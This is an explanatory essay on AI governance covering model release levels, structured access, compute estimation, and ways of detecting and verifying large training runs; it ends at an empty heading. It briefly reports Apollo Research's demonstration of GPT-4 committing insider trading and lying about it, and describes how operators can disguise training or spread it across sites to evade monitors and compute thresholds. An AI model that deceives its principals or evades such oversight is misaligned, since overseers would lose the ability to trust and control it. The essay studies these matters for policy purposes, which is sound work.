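# Open, closed and in between: separate controls for training powerful AI models and for using them

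## Training, weights and inference, and the forms a release can take

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a large file of numbers. A developer computes those numbers in a process called training, which for the most capable models takes many thousands of specialised chips and a lot of money. Afterwards, anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Governments that worry about the misuse of such models, or about losing control of them, can therefore set conditions both on training and on who may run, change or copy the trained model.

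Public debate about "open" and "closed" models tends to conflate training a model with using it. In this debate, an open model is one whose file anyone can download, and a closed model stays on its developer's servers. In July 2026, according to NDTV's opinion article *The Great AI Rift*, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter urging Washington not to restrict downloadable models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign. The letter was about downloading models, which is a separate matter from training them. The difference is easiest to see by following one model from start to finish.

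### From a training run to an answer

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in December 2024, is a useful example because it has reached users by almost every route. Like other large language models, it is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units with connections of varying strength between them. Each strength is a number called a weight. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little whenever the network makes a mistake. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for leading models, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Engineers count the computation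 in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a set number of FLOP, called a compute threshold.

Pre-training produces a base model, whose weights the developer then trains further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on a chosen set of examples, such as radiology images or sample answers to customers' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and an algorithm rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. DeepSeek made R1, a model specialised in step-by-step reasoning, by training V3 further. All of this work counts as training because it sets the model's weights. If a model refuses dangerous requests, that behaviour usually comes from the training after pre-training. Refusals are one kind of safeguard, a term for any measure that keeps a model from giving harmful help. Another kind is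 a filter outside the model that blocks certain requests. Outsiders who have the weights can also fine-tune the model, usually at a small fraction of the original training cost.

Inference means running a model once its weights are fixed. The hardware combines a question with the weights and produces an answer in small pieces of text called tokens. Reasoning models such as R1 use more computation because they write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and they often do better with more steps. Getting better results from the same weights by using more computation on each task is called inference scaling. Because of it, a model's abilities are not entirely fixed when training ends.

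People can use V3 in two ways. DeepSeek runs it as a hosted model, meaning the weights stay on the company's servers. Users get only the answers, through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. V3 is also an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights, whether or not the developer has published the data and code behind them. Anyone who downloads V3 can run it on their own hardware without needing anything more from DeepSeek.

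Developers can also copy a model's abilities without its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller models, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, other researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from stronger ones. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it does not directly advance the frontier. But the student needs only the teacher's answers, so distillation works on hosted models too, and keeping a model's weights secret does not fully prevent others from copying its abilities.

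### Six levels of release

A developer with a finished model has more than two choices. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access, using models that developers announced between 2018 and 2022:

- Fully closed. Outsiders get nothing, and may not even know that the model exists. DeepMind announced its language model Gopher but kept it in-house.
- Staged. The developer releases the model step by step over a period and looks for trouble in between, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.
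- Hosted. Users type a request and see a result, and can do little else. Midjourney offered its image generator through the chat service Discord and a web page.
- API. Outside programs can query the model, and sometimes fine-tune it, while the developer keeps the weights and can track use. OpenAI released GPT-3 this way.
- Downloadable. The weights are public but some other component, often the training data, is not. Meta's OPT-175B is Solaiman's example.
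- Fully open. Weights, data, code and documentation are all public, as with BLOOM, a multilingual model by the BigScience community of over 1,000 researchers.

The examples are dated, but current models still fit the levels. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, places Claude and GPT among the models available only through an API, lists the Kimi and GLM series from China as open-weight, and reserves "open source" for models such as OLMo and Pythia, whose developers also publish data and code. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, with a good part of their data public. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) defines open source AI as the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system, and argues that weights alone do not provide all of these freedoms. Mozilla's analysts checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source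 AI* (2026) and found none that included the data recipe the Initiative's definition requires. A Swiss public consortium has shown that full publication is still possible by releasing the weights, data and training code for a national model.

A release that leaves out the training data seriously limits anyone who wants to reproduce the model or audit its sources. But the weights are enough for someone who wants to misuse the model, which is why most of the policy argument concerns weights.

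Solaiman's levels are not entirely consistent. "Staged" describes a schedule, and GPT-2, which was released in stages, ended up as a plain download. Developers can also gate access at several of the levels by choosing who gets in, but gating works badly for files because recipients can pass them on. Stability AI first offered its image model Stable Diffusion in hosted form and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. The levels also differ in whether a developer can reverse them. A developer can move from hosted access to an API and back again, but can't take back a model that people have downloaded.

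### GPT-2 and structured access

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million weights. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

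In the interval, OpenAI watched public forums and shared the unreleased versions with four research partners. The company's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), reported minimal evidence of misuse. Some people discussed misuse, but they showed little technical skill. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this is weak evidence about the most capable attackers, because state-backed groups do not plan on public forums. The partners' findings were less reassuring. In one group of readers at Cornell, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a human had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples. Automatic detectors reached accuracies in the low to mid 90s, but OpenAI thought a working system would need at least 99.9%.

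By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups who had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion weights. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, since a motivated actor could reproduce the model from what was already public. Staged release therefore gave OpenAI some months to observe a model that seems to have done little harm, and each stage was still irreversible. For a more dangerous model, the method helps only if the developer can stop the next stage because of what it learned from the last one, and if no rival publishes first.

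In 2020, OpenAI changed its approach with GPT-3 and sold access through an API. Shevlane (2022) generalized this practice in *Structured Access*. Earlier discussion had focused on which information about a model a developer should withhold. Shevlane thought this was a poor way to control a technology with both good and bad uses, because no amount of information permits only the good ones. For example, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users who found substitute code online had the complete chatbot, and the rest could not run it at all.

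But a model is also a tool, and a developer can let people use it without handing over its design. This arrangement is called structured access, and it has two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls keep users from escaping the use controls by altering the model or building a copy. Distillation threatens the modification and reproduction controls even when the weights never leave the server, and Shevlane suggested a quota on queries to counter it. By his standard, the release of GPT-2 was selective disclosure, although some of OpenAI's partners got a secure interface for sampling from the larger versions, which was closer to structured access.

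The obvious objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the companies that own the servers. Shevlane had two replies. The first is that governments can regulate decisions about access, as they regulate who may buy alcohol from a shop. The second is that a free download is less democratic than it looks, because it lets people use the technology as they like but gives no one a say over how others use it. The second reply is correct but does little to answer the objection, because an API customer has no say either, and less freedom. The case that structured access is better than corporate discretion therefore depends on outside rules already being in place.

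### Available and accessible

Most people may still be unable to use a published model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability, which is whether a developer has released a component and to whom, from accessibility, which is whether people can use it in practice. Accessibility depends on resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces and the skill they require) and utility (for instance, whether the model handles the user's language).

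Their comparison of four models from early 2025 shows that a model with downloadable weights can be much harder for most people to use than one with closed weights. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but its 405 billion weights fill 405 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. Running it locally at that precision took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $25,000 each, or $200,000 in total before servers and electricity. At the original precision of two bytes per weight, it needed eleven chips. The weights of OpenAI's GPT-4 were not available to anybody, but a person with a web browser and no technical training could start using the model within a minute.

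The price of hardware keeps some people from running a model for a while, but access keeps changing after the weights are released. Engineers compress weights into fewer bits, cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, and distillation produces small models from large ones. Solaiman and colleagues put the chips for running DeepSeek-V3 at about $256,000, while a model with 8 billion weights, distilled from R1, runs on a personal computer and performs fairly well for its size. A developer who publishes weights on the theory that few people can run them is assuming that computing will stay expensive.

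### What "open or closed" leaves out

The clearest gap in rules about openness is that they don't cover training. They apply only once somebody decides on a release, and by then the model exists. Its developer may already be using it internally, where outsiders know very little about it, and someone may steal it. If a training run produces a dangerous model, calling it "closed" describes only what its owner currently intends to do with it.

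The two labels also cover very different things. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that, among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, in July 2025, some were about 400 times as large as others. Size is an imperfect guide to capability, but with differences this large, a single rule for open-weight models would be too strict for the small ones or too lax for the large ones. Models also differ in which parts are open. The OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* explains that a developer can publish or withhold code, data and weights separately.

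The term "closed" also covers different arrangements. In *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (2024), Bateman, Baer and colleagues from AI companies, universities and civil society pointed out that a hosted model loses the safety advantage of being hosted if customers can freely adapt it and the provider does not monitor use. They wanted release decisions to depend on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible.

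Publishing weights differs in kind from the other steps because nobody can reverse it. The open/closed binary reflects this difference, but policy can fail to. NDTV reports that the White House's framework for reviewing advanced models before release covers only the most powerful closed systems. If so, a developer can publish a model's weights without a review, while the provider of an equally capable closed model must wait for one, even though it could switch the model off later.

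The alternative is a differentiated policy, which sets controls by stage and by a model's capability. Regulators would have different tools at each stage, and the fewest after a model has been downloaded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists tools to trace harmful models in circulation as a research need.

| Stage | What can an outsider see? | What can someone stop? | What can someone undo? |
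|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Physical traces of a large run, such as chips and data centres; little about what the model will do | The run itself | The developer can delete or retrain the weights, provided nobody has copied them |
| Hosted use | Only their own exchanges with the model; the provider can monitor everyone's | Single requests, a user's account or the whole service | The provider can withdraw access or change the model, but cannot take back answers, including those that others have used for distillation |
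| Downloaded use | The weights themselves; hardly anything about who runs them on private hardware, or why | New downloads from a repository and use on a cooperating cloud host; private copies keep working | Almost nothing, since nobody can recall the copies |

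## How counting compute reveals large training runs

A large training run leaves physical traces that can be used to estimate its size. Anyone who knows roughly how many chips ran, how fast and for how long can work out how much computation went into the model. The developer can also calculate this from the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from. If the two figures are far apart, one of them is probably incomplete.

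### The estimate

For most language models, one line of arithmetic is enough:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are roughly the model's weights. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per weight for each token. When the network processes a token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Inference consists only of this forward pass. Training also includes a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change and takes about twice as much compute, or 4 FLOP. If a developer trains on the same text twice, its tokens count twice. *Estimation*, by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, explains this reasoning and its exceptions.

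The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the formula to worked examples. One example, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives a training compute of 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

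The formula gives a decent estimate of the compute used in one stage of training, but it is a much rougher guide to what the model can do. Some models, built as a "mixture of experts", use only part of their weights on each token, and Epoch AI counts only that part. The formula ignores the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning must be added separately, and in reinforcement learning, writing out each attempt takes roughly another 2 FLOP per parameter for every token. The formula also leaves out experiments, abandoned runs and, for a distilled model, the training of its teacher.

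The second method estimates compute from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. In large runs, chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for each other, and Epoch AI puts typical utilisation at 30–50%. In another of the Commission's examples, a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s used 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Each chip therefore averaged about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, roughly half of an H100's peak speed. The method's weak point is utilisation, which outsiders seldom know. One Epoch AI analysis of training trends had utilisation estimates for only 22 models.

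When a developer publishes neither the size of a model nor the hardware used to train it, Epoch AI works from press reports or infers the compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. An estimate it labels "confident" should be within a factor of 3 of the truth nine times out of ten, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) quotes Epoch AI's central figure for GPT-4 as 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the range runs from about 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶. That range is too wide to show whether a model crossed a legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

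### A run of 10²⁶ FLOP

SB 53, a Californian law, applies when a training run exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP. A model with a trillion parameters, all active on every token, would reach that threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. If the developer's accelerators (specialised AI chips) each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the run would take 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of accelerator time, or about 69 million hours. That speed is about 40% of the H100's peak of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ with 16-bit numbers. To finish in 90 days, the developer would need about 32,000 accelerators.

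Epoch AI's method for estimating power starts with the 700 watts an H100 draws at full load. It multiplies this by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads in an efficient building, which gives about 1.4 kilowatts per accelerator. The whole cluster therefore draws about 45 megawatts.

| Length of run | Accelerators at H100 speed | Power at 1.4 kW each | Accelerators at GB200 speed |
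|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 96,000 | 135 MW | 43,000 |
| 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW | 14,000 |
| 180 days | 16,000 | 23 MW | 7,100 |
| 365 days | 7,900 | 11 MW | 3,500 |

A slower run needs fewer chips and less power at any one moment, but the same total energy, about 97 gigawatt-hours at H100 efficiency. The last column assumes the same 40% utilisation on Nvidia's later GB200, whose peak of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second cuts the number of chips needed by more than half. The site's power falls only if each GB200 draws less than 2.25 times as much as an H100. A regulator who watches for a fixed number of chips or megawatts will therefore have to revise the figure with every generation of hardware.

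These calculations are fairly accurate for a real case. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, and Rahman cites a 54-day period. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, those chips would have delivered about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the reported total is 3.8 × 10²⁵. The gap is small for an estimate of this kind, and the 54 days may not cover the whole run.

### Four properties of compute

A developer needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that compute is the easiest of these for governments to act on, because it has four useful properties:

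- Detectability. A large run needs thousands of chips, a big building and a lot of electricity.
- Excludability. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method.
- Quantifiability. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed.
- A concentrated supply chain. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs (the most common kind of accelerator), the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML built the lithography machines that TSMC relied on.

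In the same test, Sastry and colleagues rated trained models low on detectability and quantifiability, because a single copy runs on relatively little hardware and people can share copies. This is their main reason for wanting some regulation of development as well as use.

The four claims are not equally strong. The market shares date from 2020 to 2023, and Sastry and colleagues expected they might change. Quantifiability holds better for hardware than for models. Anyone with access can count the chips in a hall, but the FLOP used to train a given model depend on what those chips were doing and at what utilisation. Sastry and colleagues also concede in a footnote that measures of training compute are not yet fully standardised. Detectability is limited too, because a satellite image can reveal a data centre but not whether it is training a model, serving customers or forecasting the weather.

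### Who holds the records

Evidence about a training run sits with at least five different parties, and they know different things.

Chip makers and their distributors know how many accelerators they sold and to whom, and customs authorities record shipments across borders. These records put an upper limit on how much computing a company could have done with its own chips. A company that owns 10,000 H100s, for example, cannot have done the 90-day run above on those chips alone. But the limit is less reliable when chips may have changed hands since the first sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms for monitoring and controlling AI chips, and points out that export controls alone provide no way to verify who uses a chip after the sale. A registry that tracks each chip from the factory to the scrapyard would close much of this gap, and Ansari rates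 one as feasible in the near term.

Ansari gives the same rating to checking a chip's location. A server in a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

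Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, which already log, for billing, which accelerators each customer used and for how many hours. These logs come closer than any other outside record to the quantity a regulator wants, because chip-hours multiplied by speed and utilisation give FLOP. Ansari rates them as usable by regulators today. However, each provider's logs cover only its own customers, and no provider's logs cover training that a developer runs in its own data centre.

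Utilities and data-centre operators meter power. A steady load of 45 megawatts is hard to overlook, and dividing it by the draw per accelerator gives a rough count of chips. Power draw varies widely between training runs. The BigScience model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, an average of 150 kilowatts. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 the largest runs needed well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households. Power use is a poor guide to what the chips are computing, since a climate simulation can produce a similar load. Ansari found no published study of how often detection by power use would raise a false alarm.

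Planning authorities hold the permits for data centres, and satellites photograph the sites. Large data centres are up to several football fields in size and cost up to several billion dollars. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres drew more than 100 megawatts in 2023, which is few enough to keep track of. Because permits come before construction, regulators can learn of new capacity before anybody can train on it. But permits don't show what will run there, and most data centres host work other than AI. Inspectors can visit, but this takes a lot of labour and shows only what is happening at the time.

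Only the developer knows exactly how much compute went into training a particular model. In the EU, a developer must tell the Commission when it is developing a model with "systemic risk", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* explains that the developer must do this within two weeks of the model meeting the compute threshold, and must keep records of how it estimated the compute, whether from the hardware or the architecture. These reports are the most precise evidence but also the least independent, and Ansari's comparison of the EU, the UK and the US found that none of them had set up a technical way to check a self-reported figure.

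A regulator can learn more by comparing these records than by reading each one alone. Suppose a company reports a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but it bought 32,000 accelerators and its site drew 45 megawatts for three months. That hardware could have done ten times as much computation in that time, so the regulator can ask what the rest of the capacity was used for. The company may have a good explanation, such as a popular chatbot that kept most of the chips busy.

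### Know-your-customer checks

Chip-hours are much less informative if the cloud provider doesn't know who bought them. Know-your-customer checks require providers, like banks, to establish who their customers are. Before selling a large amount of compute, the provider verifies the customer's identity, finds out who ultimately owns the company and who runs it, and asks what the compute is for. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which the provider also adds up each customer's chip-hours and raises a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a regulatory threshold. The provider does not look at the customer's data or code, which removes one of the main objections to monitoring.

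The United States took a step in this direction in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which provided for cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when those customers trained large models. The order also set a reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second for clusters, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit peak speed. The 32,000-chip cluster in the example above would have been well below that threshold, even though a 90-day training run on it would be one of the largest that any law mentions.

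President Trump's administration rescinded the order in January 2025. Ansari takes the order as evidence that such reporting is administratively possible, but thinks its accuracy is untested where a customer has something to hide. Ansari also thinks that checking at a single provider is technically simple and that coordinating between providers is the hard part. I would give no weight to a customer's stated purpose by itself, because what a regulator can verify is the customer's identity and running total of compute.

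### Telling training from other work

The same accelerators can train a model one week and serve customers the next, so a count of chip-hours overstates training unless someone can separate the two. This problem was unresolved in 2024, when Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues asked in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* whether software could reliably sort workloads into training, inference and computing unrelated to AI. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) cited classifiers in *Governing Through the Cloud* that recognised AI workloads with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but warned that the results might not carry over to frontier clusters.

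In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Once a second, they took nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They trained a classifier on these readings to detect whether a chip was being used for training, and it was right 98.2% of the time. The classifier doesn't need access to the weights or the data, because the backward pass and weight updates leave distinctive physical signs.

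The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3% of the samples of other work as training. That error rate is good for a laboratory test but would be awkward for a regulator, because 10,000 chips doing other work would raise about 300 false alarms at any moment. The regulator could demand stronger evidence before acting, but would then miss more real training. Accuracy also fell when operators disguised their training in ways that were new to the classifier. It averaged 92% in those tests and dropped to 43% in the worst case, where the operator had studied the classifier's inner workings. Training across several chips was easier to recognise, at 99.6% or better, although the largest machines in the study had only eight chips.

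All of this assumes the readings are genuine, but they reach the regulator through software that the chip's operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari therefore state that their result requires tamper-resistant hardware. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead put the sensor outside the chip. They clamped a current probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

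Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four kinds of disguise, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. They trained the classifier on three kinds at a time and tested it on the remaining one. It caught at least 99% of the disguised training for three of the kinds and 48–88% for the fourth. An extra rule raised the fourth figure to at least 98%, but they designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so it may work less well against a new one. The probe requires physical access to the chip and probably a permanent presence on site. The experiment used one chip, whereas the run in the worked example would use 32,000.

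### What the hardware could prove

The chips themselves would provide a better record. Ansari sorted the 20 mechanisms by readiness and found that the ones governments could use now are mostly records and administrative powers, such as billing data, power meters, inspections and export controls. Most of the mechanisms that would let one country verify another's claims still need research.

One method is a meter on the chip that counts FLOP directly. The H100 already has such counters for debugging, but Ansari considers them weak evidence when an operator wants to mislead. Another method is proof of learning, in which the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals during training and records the data used between them. A verifier then repeats a few stretches of the training and checks that they lead from one saved copy to the next. This would link a particular model to a particular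 amount of computation, which power meters and sales records cannot do, but the protocols are still immature.

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters will take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it will take four more years before enough of the world's chips have them. Over the same period, chip manufacturing may become less concentrated, which would make it harder to get meters into every chip. The ratings are one reviewer's reading of published proposals, though a cautious one, since Ansari took the lower rating wherever sources disagreed. Nuclear inspectors rely on seals that reveal tampering, and Ansari argues that AI hardware should also reveal tampering but does not have to be impossible to break into.

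### Training spread over many sites

Power and building records are most informative when a run takes place at one site. Developers normally put chips together in a cluster because the chips constantly exchange updates over very fast links. Newer methods reduce this traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model on its own share of the data for a while before the sites combine what their copies have learned. Kryś and colleagues reported in a July 2025 review that these methods often cut communication by a factor of up to 500.

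Their paper distinguishes distributed from decentralised training, which policy debates tend to confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. Developers do this mainly because no single site can supply enough electricity, and they are still easy to identify. In decentralised training, many contributors pool their chips over the internet without a central coordinator. Start-ups had trained models of about 10 billion parameters with chips on different continents, but the models did worse on benchmarks than others of their size, and no project had yet removed central coordination entirely. If such projects grow, a regulator may find no one to hold responsible and no obvious way to stop a run.

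Kryś and colleagues still concluded that compute would remain important. The new methods change where the chips can be, but a frontier model still needs just as many. Large companies can also adopt any improvement the start-ups find. The researchers also see benefits in decentralised training, including a counterweight to those companies and a way to learn from private data that never leaves its owner.

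In a May 2026 study, Rahman used a simulator fitted to published experiments to estimate what a well-funded developer could train over ordinary internet connections in up to two years. The study assumed that every cluster stayed below the size at which a strict proposed treaty would require owners to register it. The estimated hardware cost was $1.6 million for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, $31 million for 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶. Rahman concluded that distributed training could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold, and that current technical countermeasures are insufficient.

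Distributed training becomes much more expensive relative to training in one place as runs get larger. At 10²⁵ FLOP, it costs about three times as much. At 10²⁶ FLOP, by the arithmetic above, one ordinary cluster running for the same two years would need about 3,900 H100s. These would cost roughly $200 million at Rahman's prices, so the distributed run costs around twenty times as much. It would also produce a worse model, about as good as one from a well-designed central run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For now, the gap in enforcement is therefore much wider at the lower thresholds than at the frontier.

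The figures at the top of the range are also the least certain. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated far beyond them. The largest published run of this type, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/200 of 10²⁶. In some respects it did better than the simulation's assumptions, so the estimates could be too high or too low.

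Rahman's proposed remedies are mostly conventional: a chip registry, rewards for whistleblowers, inspections at short notice, financial investigation, and registration rules that consider a cluster's memory as well as its speed. The registry is especially useful against distributed training. Spreading a run over many small sites makes it harder to detect by satellite, but it also wastes computation, so the developer has to buy more chips in total from a handful of suppliers.

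## What a compute count does not say about a model

Suppose a regulator knows from complete compute records that a company used 10²⁶ FLOP on one training run. It can conclude that the run was expensive and that few companies could have paid for it. It still doesn't know what kind of model the company trained, what the model will be able to do, or how the model will behave once people use it.

### The kind of model and its behaviour

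Some dangerous models need very little compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) describes MegaSyn, a program that designs molecules for drug discovery. When researchers made it look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Some were known agents, and others were new compounds that the software predicted to be at least as deadly, though making such a molecule is a separate problem. No threshold designed for large language models would apply to a program like this, or to AlphaFold, DeepMind's model of protein structure, which took minimal compute by comparison.

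A government can set a lower threshold for such models, as the United States did in Executive Order 14110, which set 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) doubts this figure. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without seeming any more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data to just under half of the training set. Sensors that detect training from a chip's power draw would not reveal this, because they don't measure what the data contains.

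A compute count is even less informative about behaviour. Hooker gives the example of two models trained with the same number of FLOP, only one of which has had safety training. That model poses much less risk. Models can also behave in unwanted ways without being instructed to. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the testing organisation Apollo Research showed that GPT-4 could engage in insider trading and then lie about it.

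### From compute to capability

Compute is most informative about what a general-purpose model will be able to do. More compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and models with a lower loss usually do better on real tasks. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give a widely used formula for the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

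N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large the model gets, because no model can predict text perfectly. Researchers find the other constants by fitting the curve to training runs. As N and D grow, both fractions shrink, so the loss falls smoothly but more and more slowly.

A compute count fixes only the product of N, the number of weights, and D, the number of training tokens. For example, 10²⁴ FLOP can train 100 billion weights on 1.7 trillion tokens, or 10 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens. The two models would generally have different losses, and the smaller one would need about a tenth as much compute to run.

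To get from loss to performance on a task, researchers often fit an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−b(L₀ − L))) + d

Here d is the accuracy at the bottom of the curve, a is the height of the climb, b is its steepness and L₀ is the loss at the midpoint. While a model is at the bottom of the curve, its loss can fall a long way without visibly improving accuracy. Accuracy then rises over a short range of loss. For example, early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

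Researchers disagree about whether such jumps are real. Critics argue that they come from how testers score answers. If a model has to give five-digit answers and gets each digit right half the time, only about 3% of its answers will be entirely correct. If it gets 80% of digits right, 33% of its answers will be correct, and at 95% of digits, 77% will be. Steady progress on digits therefore looks like a leap when testers count only fully correct answers. Pistillo and colleagues reply that the whole answer is often what matters, just as people judge a self-driving car by how often it crashes. The critics may well be right that the underlying progress is smooth, but this helps a regulator only if somebody knows which quantity to track, and nobody may know that for a danger no model has yet posed.

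Hooker adds that the evidence for these scaling laws is thin. Researchers have shown that the laws predict loss, but results for specific abilities are often inconsistent. Many of the laws rest on fewer than 100 data points, because each point requires training an entire model. Code generation has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have improved much more erratically. Policymakers also want to predict further ahead than engineers do when they plan the next run, and the laws are least reliable over long extrapolations.

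### Why equal compute gives unequal capability

Even a perfect curve would apply to only one way of building models. Developers keep changing the curve's constants by removing duplicates and low-quality text from the training data, so that models learn more per FLOP, and by finding better network designs and training methods. Hooker found that the best average score on a public leaderboard among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59% to 77.15% in two years. She also notes that Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 22 times as many parameters. These comparisons are weaker than they look because they account for size but not compute. A small model trained on much more text can use as many FLOP as a large one, so part of the gain may come from extra compute.

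Distillation also separates compute from capability, because a student model's count leaves out its teacher's training, which may appear only in another company's records.

With reinforcement learning, the stage at which a developer uses its compute matters as well as the total. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable OpenAI model, though OpenAI has not published either figure. The likely reason is that OpenAI relied less on pre-training a very large model and more on the training that comes afterwards. By contrast, according to Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for Grok 4, roughly 10²⁶ FLOP, but performance doesn't seem to have improved significantly.

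Grok 4 also weakens the case for a recommendation in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) by Heim and Koessler, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They wanted regulators to count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. That rule would leave out about half of Grok 4's compute.

The last reason is inference scaling. The clearest measurement of its effect comes from DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. Ord reports that the trained network alone had an Elo rating (a standard measure of playing strength) of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. When the same network guided a search through thousands of possible continuations, its rating was 5,185, far above any human player. Go suits this method unusually well because its rules determine who has won. Among language tasks, the gains are also largest in mathematics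 and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

### How a threshold ages

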